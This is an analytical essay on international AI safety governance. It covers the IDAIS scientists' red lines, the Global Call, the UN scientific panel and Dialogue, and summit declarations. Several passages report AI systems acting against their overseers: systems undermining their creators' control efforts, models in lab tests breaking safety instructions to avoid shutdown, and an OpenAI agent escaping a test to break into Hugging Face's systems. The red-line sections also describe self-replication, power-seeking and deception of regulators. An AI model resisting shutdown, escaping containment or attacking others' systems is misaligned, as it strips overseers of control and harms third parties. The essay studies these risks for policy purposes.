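Nineteen people, four of them from institutions in China, signed the first statement at Ditchley Park near Oxford. According to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by Russell's research centre, CHAI, they wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level. Registration would cover copies and adaptations of open models, because officials could not see who was building or using them. Governments would also monitor large data centres, and independent auditors would examine each developer's security and the safety of its models.

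The Oxford group also proposed red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. Developers would have to satisfy regulators, during training as well as before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. The Chinese text also makes this a condition of the regulators' approval, which comes close to requiring a licence. Russell said that if developers could not show that their approach was safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems."

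The second group met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and proposed where the lines should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do:

- *Copy or improve itself* "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes building a new system of similar or greater ability. A system with copies on other people's computers could survive an attempt to switch it off.
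- *Seek power*, by taking actions that "unduly increase its power and influence". An AI agent might, for example, collect passwords or money that its task does not require.
- *Help to develop weapons*, by substantially improving anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or by violating the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- *Carry out cyberattacks* on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
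- *Deceive its designers or regulators* consistently about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines. A model that can do this can also pass the tests for the other four.

The Beijing group wanted to enforce the red lines through trade. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an international audit would determine whether its rules met a global standard. A country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, which they could do with thorough tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

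### A public good and a coordinating body

In Venice, in September 2024, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good". Economists use *public good* for something that benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, as a lighthouse does. A country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects every other country too, so each is tempted to leave the work to someone else. The group asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over what AI can do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three recommendations:

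1. States should make emergency agreements, under which their safety authorities register models, report incidents and plan how to respond. An international body would bring the authorities together.
2. Before releasing a model above a set level of capability, a developer should have to produce a *safety case*, a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the system is safe. Independent auditors should check it.
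3. Governments and philanthropists should pay for research on verification, so that states can check what developers, and perhaps other states, claim about safety.

The Venice group also introduced *early-warning thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below them would need only limited testing.

One signatory was Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at the Singaporean regulator that helped write the first Singapore Consensus a few months later. The regulator therefore knew the case for discussing rules when it helped run a meeting that did not discuss them.

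Participants in the fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, treated loss of control as a present problem. They wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They called for compulsory safety evaluations before release and monitoring afterwards. They also wanted verifiable red lines, an international body to coordinate standards and checks, and more research on systems that are safe by design, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

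### Why London turned to criminals and terrorists

The fifth dialogue, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, covered fewer dangers. The scientists asked states to recognise a common threat from people who use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, and to commit to preventing it. They expected that within a year people with very few resources would be able to carry out some kinds of cyberattack that only states could before. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the statement in English and Chinese. A request that states work together on prevention appears only in the Chinese version.

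The measures are more specific than the earlier ones. Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability above which a company must test a model before release and, if necessary, delay the release. A legal compact would make the agreement binding. People who defend computer systems would get early access to powerful models to fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Firms that make synthetic DNA would have to screen their orders. Each leading AI country would build its own capacity to test models and so would not have to admit a rival's engineers.

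The scientists said they focused on non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals, because the threat was urgent. Abilities that once required a state's resources were spreading quickly, they wrote, and the danger was most acute in cyberattacks. Politics probably contributed too, since a criminal who shuts down hospitals is an enemy of both Washington and Beijing, and neither has to limit its own armed forces or intelligence services to oppose him. The Chinese text defines non-state actors as those who act without a government's authorisation, so it leaves out hackers who work for a state. American and Chinese experts on biological weapons had found similar common ground in Beijing in November 2025. The first request in their joint statement, published by NTI, an American group that works on nuclear and biological threats, was for more cooperation against misuse by non-state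 actors.

The subject the scientists chose in London left out most of the danger that governments and AI companies create themselves. They mentioned loss of control only as a later risk, and said the trouble with cyberattacks should serve as a warning of it. They did not use the term "red line". They asked for a delay, which need not be permanent, whereas in Oxford they had wanted operators to shut down a system that crossed a line.

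But the London statement also filled a gap in the Beijing rule on cyberattacks, which covered only attacks that an AI system carries out on its own. A gang that directed an AI system to attack a power grid might not have broken that rule. The scientists narrowed the danger they described more than they weakened the remedy, because a legal compact that can delay a product is still a governance demand.

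### The Global Call and the Rome Declaration

In September 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa presented the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* to the United Nations General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms" in place, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Yao, Zhang and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organisers endorse no particular red lines and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

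The organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them more clearly at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year they wanted either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by ministers launching them. Even if this plan had succeeded, governments would only have been starting to negotiate a treaty by the organisers' deadline for enforcing one.

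In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments were still far from an enforceable agreement. Safety was the top priority for most groups in the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, but governments gave priority to capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment. The United States took part only at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

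In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission moved somewhat closer to the campaign's aims by calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 24 November, the UN secretary-general asked countries to establish safeguards within a year, in effect by late 2027 (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*).

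Nobel laureates and others made a further appeal in July 2026, at a meeting on a papal estate outside Rome. Their Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), covers AI and nuclear weapons and ends with a line from the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. They asked governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown possible by setting up shared means of verification and evaluation. They also called for a treaty against reckless use of AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

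### What one red line would need

The rule against AI systems copying or improving themselves appears in the Beijing statement, among the Global Call's examples and, in part, in the Rome Declaration. Before anyone could enforce it, negotiators would have to agree on how to define the prohibited behavior, how to test for it, what threshold counts as a violation, who would carry out inspections and what would happen after a violation.

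The three texts define the red line on AI self-improvement differently. The Beijing scientists required both human approval and human assistance, so an AI system that improved itself unaided would break the rule even if its developer had told it to. The Global Call requires only "explicit human authorization" and covers only significant improvements. The Nobel laureates would allow even fully automated self-improvement if people could monitor and halt it. A company that let AI agents design its next model overnight while engineers watched, ready to stop them, would probably break the Beijing rule but neither of the others. That difference would matter a great deal to an AI company, because automating its research could put it ahead of its competitors.

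To test for self-copying, researchers could put a model on an isolated network, give it access to its own weights and a second computer, and see whether it can start a working copy. Self-improvement is harder to test because it may take weeks and a lot of computing power, and because human engineers usually do some of the work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory included self-replication and uncontrolled AI research in a risk framework in July 2025, and a companion report checked 18 leading models against the framework's warning signs and red lines, according to the *Special Edition* by Concordia AI, which helped write the framework.

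The threshold must require more than the ability to make a copy, since ordinary computer worms can do that. The danger is greater if the copy can also buy or steal computing power and keep running when people try to stop it. Negotiators would have to decide how many of these steps a model may complete and at what success rate, which measurements could inform but not settle. They could set an early-warning threshold at the first step, so that testers look more closely before a model can do the rest.

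Inspectors would need to examine a model before its release, while only the developer has it. The Venice group wanted independent auditors to have access to a developer's staff, systems and records. The organisers of the Global Call suggest an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Beijing scientists proposed an international audit of each country's regulations. Rivals might accept this more easily because it could leave laboratory inspections to national regulators, but each government would then have to trust its rival's inspectors.

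Somebody must be able to impose the consequence. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, as the Oxford group wanted, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Exclusion from world markets would hurt a small country more than the United States or China, which have large markets and could retaliate. The London group's proposal to delay a release is the mildest penalty and probably the most practical, but it does nothing about a model that might escape from its developer's computers.

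### Is there time for research first?

Supporters of red lines say that the usual route, from shared research to trust and then to rules, is too slow for AI. Seismologists spent 20 years designing the monitoring system for nuclear tests. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold a year. Public models could manage tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and, on a newer and harder set, tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026.

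People inside the companies have made the argument too. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who opposes a general pause, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would be a mild version of the Beijing rule on self-improvement, since it would slow the process without forbidding it.

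Pachocki, who had signed the Global Call, proposed that developers agree on common limits to what their models can do and stay within them until they can understand and monitor AI better. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomed this but thought the limits would be "symbolic at best" if only the United States adopted them.

Rapid progress makes rules more urgent but also harder to write. Fauchet expects any standard to need revision within a year or two. METR found that abilities are becoming harder to measure, and a red line is of little use if testers cannot tell whether a model has crossed it. Rapid progress is therefore a reason both to set rules soon and to do more research on testing. The two can happen at the same time, and the Venice group asked for both.

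A different reply is that an earlier start may not bring an earlier treaty. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. But an earlier start could still bring a better treaty, since ministers who want an agreement within weeks will probably take up a draft that already exists, much as test ban negotiators took up the seismologists' monitoring system in the 1990s.

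### A hearing in Beijing

The dialogues have given scientists access to powerful people, especially in China. At the 2024 meeting in Beijing, the participants presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), but this is the organisers' own account.

The Shanghai group also met senior officials. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had signed three of the statements by then, held further meetings around the World AI Conference, which opened in the city the day after the dialogue ended. He met a vice minister of science and technology, and he and Yao met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports that Chen spoke of developing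 a "robust governance framework". Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, but notes that the official accounts do not specify which risks he and the officials discussed.

None of the five dialogues took place in the United States, and the organisers' accounts of the first four name no serving American official. The scientists therefore had much less opportunity to persuade the American government than the Chinese one.

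The China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of leading research institutions, appeared in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in other countries. That July it ran the conference's first plenary session on safety, where an official from China's main economic planning agency confirmed that the government supported it. The association also released a new version of voluntary safety commitments, which 22 companies had signed. The new version added a promise to take part in international dialogues on safety, but it dropped any mention of AI agents and did not define the advanced risks that companies were supposed to prevent.

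The Venice group had asked states to support such institutes five months before the association appeared. But Britain and the United States had already set up theirs before that request, and China had reason to want to be represented alongside them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the Chinese government's backing mainly to its wish to take part in global discussions. The government's immediate priority was economic growth through AI.

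The framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory is the clearest evidence that anyone has applied the scientists' proposals. It contains red lines and early-warning indicators, and covers self-replication, deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue, and its researchers signed the statement. But the framework is a guideline for developers, and no law requires companies to follow it.

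Official Chinese texts resemble the statements but do not repeat them. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the 2025 conference, proposes emergency responses and safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, much as the Venice group did, but the safety provisions that Concordia AI lists include no red lines. Some of the official language also predates the dialogues. In July 2023, three months before the Oxford meeting, China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", in a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The scientists may have strengthened a concern that Chinese officials already had.

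The one clear red line that Washington and Beijing have agreed on is that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which their leaders accepted in 2024. It was not among the five red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing, and it restricts how governments use AI, not what companies may build. By September 2026, catastrophic risk from AI had reached the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The misbehaviour of American models that summer is at least as likely a cause as the scientists' statements.

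### Who signed, and for whom

Critics can say that the signatories are self-selected. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such events, focuses on meetings about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, attended mainly by technical experts who do not represent their governments. A scientist who thinks those risks are fanciful has little reason to attend, so agreement among those who do is less impressive than it looks. Even people who sign may have doubts. Marcus explained in *AI red lines* that he signed the Global Call although he could not fully endorse its claim that AI could "soon" far surpass human abilities.

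Of the leading American AI companies whose employees contributed to the Singapore Consensus, only Anthropic had an employee among the signatories of the first four IDAIS statements. The organisers may not have invited employees of the others, since they wanted senior scientists. Still, company lawyers would surely be more comfortable with an employee endorsing a list of research topics than a demand for compulsory audits.

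Chinese participants made up nearly half of the 32 signatories in Shanghai. They included two people from a research institute under the industry ministry, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. ByteDance's head of research and the chief executive of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had signed in Beijing. The prediction that talk of rules drives delegations away therefore seems wrong for Chinese experts, at least when they attend as individuals, though it may be right for American companies.

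Another objection is that these scientists have no mandate, so they cannot commit a government to anything, and a minister can praise their statement and then do nothing about it. The scientists could reply, as their predecessors at Pugwash could, that people with a mandate would not have been free to write it.

The most serious objection is that the lines are too vague to check. For example, the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks only if it did "serious" financial damage, and the statement gives no figure. It would be similarly hard to judge whether a system had gained power "unduly" or helped a weapon designer "substantially".

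The Beijing scientists knew this and called for methods to make the red lines usable before any model was likely to cross them. The Venice group added thresholds, and the 2026 Singapore report again called for red lines that testers can apply. Diplomats might even prefer loose wording at first, because two rivals can both accept a ban on "serious" damage while disagreeing about how much damage is serious. They would have to settle that before the first inspection, and an American negotiator would want to know whether the Hugging Face break-in counted.

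## Scientific assessment kept apart from negotiation at the United Nations

A host can also cover both research and rules by giving each its own meeting. Scientists assess the evidence in one body and governments discuss how to respond in another, so a dispute over rules need not stop the scientific work. The United Nations chose this arrangement for AI in August 2025 and has used a similar one for climate change since the 1990s.

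### How governments approve climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, reviews published research and does none of its own. Its reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. IPCC scientists can tell governments how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause, but they leave the question of who should emit less to the UN climate negotiations.

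Each main report opens with a short Summary for Policymakers, which delegates from the member governments review line by line over several days. A sentence normally stays in only if no government keeps objecting to it. The scientists who wrote the report attend and can refuse a change that contradicts its chapters.

Once a government has approved the findings, it is awkward for it to dispute them later. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both large oil exporters, resisted a sentence that said people were affecting the climate. After a long argument over which adjective to use, the delegates accepted that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence. When governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on cutting emissions two years later, those that had been in Madrid could not easily say that human influence on the climate was still an open question.

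This arrangement makes IPCC reports cautious and slow. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed charts that grouped emissions by countries' income from the summary, because some feared that others would use them in the next treaty negotiations. The data stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. A complete round of reports takes five to seven years.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC, along with dozens of other international bodies, even though member governments can object to every line of the panel's summaries for policymakers.

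Line-by-line approval would probably work worse for AI. An American or Chinese delegate could object to any sentence that embarrassed a company from their country, and a report that took five years would describe models no longer in use.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley summit of November 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well developers can manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety, chairs the report. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

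The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves out policy recommendations, stating that it "does not endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach". Some critics think that a purely technical account of AI risk is already political, but omitting recommendations means the scientists don't have to agree on a law. The Singapore Consensus complements the report by proposing what researchers should study next.

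Governments have less control over the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) than over an IPCC summary. Each participating government nominates an adviser who comments on drafts, but the more than 100 experts who contribute have full discretion over the content, according to the report. This makes a yearly edition possible. It also means that a minister can nominate an adviser and later reject the findings without contradicting anything the government has approved.

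In 2025, 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers, as did the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In 2026 the number of countries fell to 29. China stayed, but Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the second edition. American researchers still helped to write it.

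Leaving out rules does not guarantee that governments will stay involved. The 2026 edition made no recommendations and was not binding, yet the United States, which has the most powerful AI companies, withdrew its support. The US government may have wanted to avoid any international process on AI, whatever the agenda. If so, no host could have won it back by making the programme more technical. The American scientists kept working, which suggests that a host can lose a government's support and still keep its experts.

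### Forty scientists and an annual meeting

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. Each year they publish a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and other organisations together for up to two days a year to discuss topics including safety, human rights, open-source AI and help for developing countries.

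The two bodies meet only when the panel presents its report to the Dialogue. The Dialogue is not a negotiation. Its two co-chairs write a summary in their own name, and the resolution gives it no power to adopt rules. After the United States criticised the plan, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that regulation "stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions", as quoted in NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

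The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote, so neither the United States nor China formally opposed it. The two bodies appealed to different groups of states. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the European Union had pressed for an independent scientific panel. Iraq, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, insisted that poorer countries get help and a real say.

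Under the resolution, the secretary-general proposes 40 members for the panel and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. Candidates have to disclose financial and other conflicts of interest. The members decide what the panel publishes without government approval of the text, so governments that want to influence the science have to do so when the Assembly appoints the members.

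The consensus broke down over who would sit on the panel. In February 2026 the secretary-general put forward 40 people, chosen from what The Republic reported were about 2,600 candidates. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. China and Russia voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

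The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She objected to the two bodies as if they were one project, although only the Dialogue discusses rules. Linking them may therefore have reduced American goodwill toward the panel. But the International AI Safety Report also lost American support that month, and it had no link to a UN forum.

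The panel has two American members, the same number as China, and includes scientists listed under Russia, Iran, Israel and Singapore. Members do not represent governments, so the two Americans kept their seats despite the American vote.

### Leaving out the armed forces

The resolution limits both bodies to "the non-military domain". This probably made it easier to adopt, since neither Washington nor Beijing would want 191 other governments discussing its weapons. But the most capable models have both civilian and military uses, and the resolution gives the panel no guidance on how to treat them. In practice the scientists wrote about attacks by criminals and other private actors. Even António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went outside the limit when he opened the first Dialogue, again calling for controls on autonomous weapons, Brookings noted.

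Military AI has separate forums, which have won little support from the United States and China. The UN General Assembly addressed the subject in its own resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit in Spain endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI, and that the United States and China both declined. Nine months later, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. They were apparently more willing to make a bilateral commitment than to sign a document that dozens of other countries had helped write.

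### The first report and the first Dialogue

The panel published its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in July. Its members warned that AI's abilities were improving faster than methods for managing the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and growing evidence that some did not. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The report also covers jobs, health care, child safety and the dominance of the United States, which has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China, which has 15%.

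The AI panel's forty members, from so many countries, could agree on this partly because they affirmed broad agreement with the findings without having to endorse every point. An IPCC summary carries more weight with governments because they have accepted each line, but the AI panel produced its report less than five months after it was appointed.

It also went out of date quickly. The panel cited a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. By November, METR put the figure at about 3.6 months. The panel had anticipated this problem, which it called an "evidence dilemma" because officials need evidence to make good decisions but may decide too late if they wait for it. Publishing more often would help only a little, because some dangers may produce no clear evidence until they have harmed someone.

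The panel's co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, who had presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines to the General Assembly the previous September. Both have publicly asked governments for limits that their panel is not allowed to recommend. In Geneva they kept to the mandate and declined to propose policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. A suspicious government could still point to their other work. Separating the two bodies does not keep people with policy views off the panel, because scientists who know enough to assess catastrophic risk often have opinions about how to prevent it.

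The report comes close to giving advice in places. Its executive summary calls for sustained investment in countries' capacity to "shape, evaluate and deploy AI". That is a policy recommendation by most standards, but few governments would object to it, whereas a recommendation to stop training certain models would have caused an argument.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand.

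Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, as IISD reported. Civil society groups wanted the co-chairs' summary to include red lines against mass surveillance by face or fingerprint, among other uses, and against AI that makes weapons of mass destruction more dangerous. The co-chairs found agreement on other matters. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

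- AI has great promise, but countries must weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit.
- Governments and developers must protect human rights, and children in particular.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these would have stopped a company from releasing anything. That is unsurprising, since most of the 163 delegations came from countries that build no leading AI models and want access to the technology more than limits on it. China has encouraged this emphasis. When the Assembly appointed the panel, the Chinese delegate asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and in Geneva China's ambassador spoke about gaps between countries. A smaller meeting of the states that build the most powerful models could devote more time to catastrophic risk, but it would have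 a weaker claim to speak for everyone a catastrophe would affect.

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, may come closer to a negotiation. The resolution requires the Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that unless the General Assembly renews its mandate.

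### Do broader texts lose countries?

One argument for separating science from rules is that governments may not sign a text about rules. The AI summits since 2023 provide some evidence on this, especially the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 was a mild governance text. Its signatories, including the United States and China, agreed to identify shared risks and develop policies to address them, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They also wanted the developers of the most capable models to be open about their plans for measuring and controlling dangerous abilities. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments and companies went further and agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before release. China was not part of that group,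 so the host had effectively kept the more specific proposal separate from the discussions that included China.

The Paris summit had a wider agenda. France, which hosted it with India, dropped "safety" from the name, calling it the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries, including China, signed the statement, which covered access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration as well as safety. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could destroy the industry in its infancy. That seems to support the view that broader agendas lose participants.

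But Britain gave nearly the opposite reason. Its government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and did not properly address national security. The statement covered more subjects but gave Britain less of what it wanted, and Britain might have signed a text that was stronger on security. The American refusal also came three weeks after Trump took office. The Biden administration had signed the Bletchley Declaration, so the change of government may explain the difference between the two summits better than the change of agenda.

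Other texts help to separate these explanations.

| Text | Main subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Shared concern about the most capable models | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Safety, including thresholds for severe risk | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Access, jobs, environment and safety | Did not sign | Signed |
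| UN resolution, August 2025 | The panel and the Dialogue | Did not call a vote | Did not call a vote |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Evidence only | Declined to back it | Nominated an adviser |
| Military AI declaration, February 2026 | Responsible use by armed forces | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on AI | Signed | Signed |

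The table does not show that a governance agenda makes both powers withdraw or that a scientific one makes them take part. The Trump administration refused the Paris statement and declined to back a report that contained only evidence, but it let the UN resolution pass and signed the New Delhi declaration. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes the White House adviser Michael Kratsios as saying in New Delhi, the day before the declaration came out, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Evidently a government can hold that position and still sign a text that imposes no obligations on it.

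In 2024 the United States introduced a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and China introduced one on building AI capacity in poorer countries. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote.

This suggests that mentioning rules does not by itself drive either delegation away, as long as the rules are general. The closest test of specific rules was Seoul, where the ministers discussed thresholds and China attended but did not sign. This is only one case, and China may have disliked the group of countries more than the thresholds. It is also unclear how much a host gains by keeping both powers if the text then has to be so vague that neither changes anything.

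The American position may leave room for narrower subjects. In June 2026 a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). American officials who would avoid a meeting about global governance might therefore attend one on misuse by criminals and terrorists, the subject the International Dialogues chose in London.

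### Questions from negotiators to scientists

Keeping scientists out of rule-making is a disadvantage when a rule depends on a number. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals to regulate AI models by the number of calculations used to train them. The strictest proposed threshold is 10²¹ calculations, and the most lenient is 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. Like the Geneva experts of 1958, scientists could not choose a threshold by measurement alone, but they could tell negotiators which existing models each threshold would cover and what those models can do.

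When climate negotiators concluded the Paris Agreement in 2015, they asked the IPCC what would happen if the world warmed by 1.5 degrees Celsius. Its scientists reported in 2018 that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5 degrees and by more than 99% at two degrees. The scientists made the choice between the two limits much clearer but left it to governments.

The UN's AI panel could do the same within its mandate, since the resolution lets it write briefs on particular themes. Governments at the Dialogue could ask, for instance, how many dangerous models a compulsory test would probably catch. The first briefs will cover the environment, child safety and how well existing governance measures work. The brief on governance measures could help negotiators, but none of the briefs is specifically about loss of control or biological weapons.

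A Chinese-led group has proposed linking evidence more closely to negotiations. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published the plan in a report dated November 2025, which appeared in an online research archive a year later. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors included employees of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent but nobody from an American university or AI company.

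The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls its approach "Scientific Assessment + Tiered Dialogue". A new mechanism, supported by the UN panel, would identify risks from the most advanced AI, classify them and give early warning. A risk's class would determine who discussed it. Experts would handle ordinary risks in routine exchanges. Professional organisations would join when a risk concerned a particular field, such as aviation or medicine. Government representatives and, if necessary, national leaders would discuss the most sensitive risks or those that might affect whole societies.

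The tiered plan would correct a weakness in the UN's arrangement. At present, if the panel learned in August that a new model could escape its developer's control, the next Dialogue would be nine months away and would also have to cover schools and data centres. Under the plan, ministers could meet about that danger alone while experts continued to exchange information about other issues.

Deciding which tier a risk belongs in would be difficult. A government whose company had built the dangerous model would have good reason to argue for the lowest tier. Scientists could measure what the model does, but calling a risk "systemic" would be a political act because it would summon national leaders. It would also stretch the panel's mandate, which is to summarise existing research rather than raise alarms.

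The rest of the report would make the plan harder for Washington to accept. It criticises export controls and "small cliques" of countries that write their own rules, and it envisages a UN platform with oversight powers and treaties that bind member states. The American government rejects both ideas. China has also worked outside the UN. In July 2026, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to set up its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. A month earlier, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth.

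However, the tiers do not depend on the platform. American and Chinese experts could exchange findings on ordinary risks without a new treaty, and the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could carry an urgent warning to senior officials. The two sides would still need to agree beforehand on what counts as urgent.

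## Whether treating AI risk as technical is a political choice

The United Nations gave AI science to one body and the discussion of rules to another, which assumes that people can tell the two apart. Some sociologists and safety engineers doubt this. In their view, calling a risk technical is already a political decision, because it settles who gets to speak about the risk and what they can propose. If they are right, a host who limits a meeting to research is taking a political position.

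### One break-in, three explanations

The OpenAI agent that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems illustrates the argument. An engineer could blame the agent's training, which allowed it to pursue a goal by means its developers never intended. A security inspector could blame the laboratory for containing the agent badly. An economist could blame competition, which pushes companies to test dangerous agents in a hurry. All three could be right, but the engineer would recommend better training methods, the inspector would recommend enforceable rules for laboratories, and the economist would recommend an agreement between competitors to slow down.

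A host who puts only the engineer's explanation of AI risk on the programme gives engineers the authority to say what should happen next. Nobody at the meeting has to ask who owns the model, whether an army wants to use it, or why the company was in a hurry. This choice has political effects even if the host only meant to keep the American and Chinese delegations from leaving, because it suits companies that dislike regulation and governments that want AI weapons.

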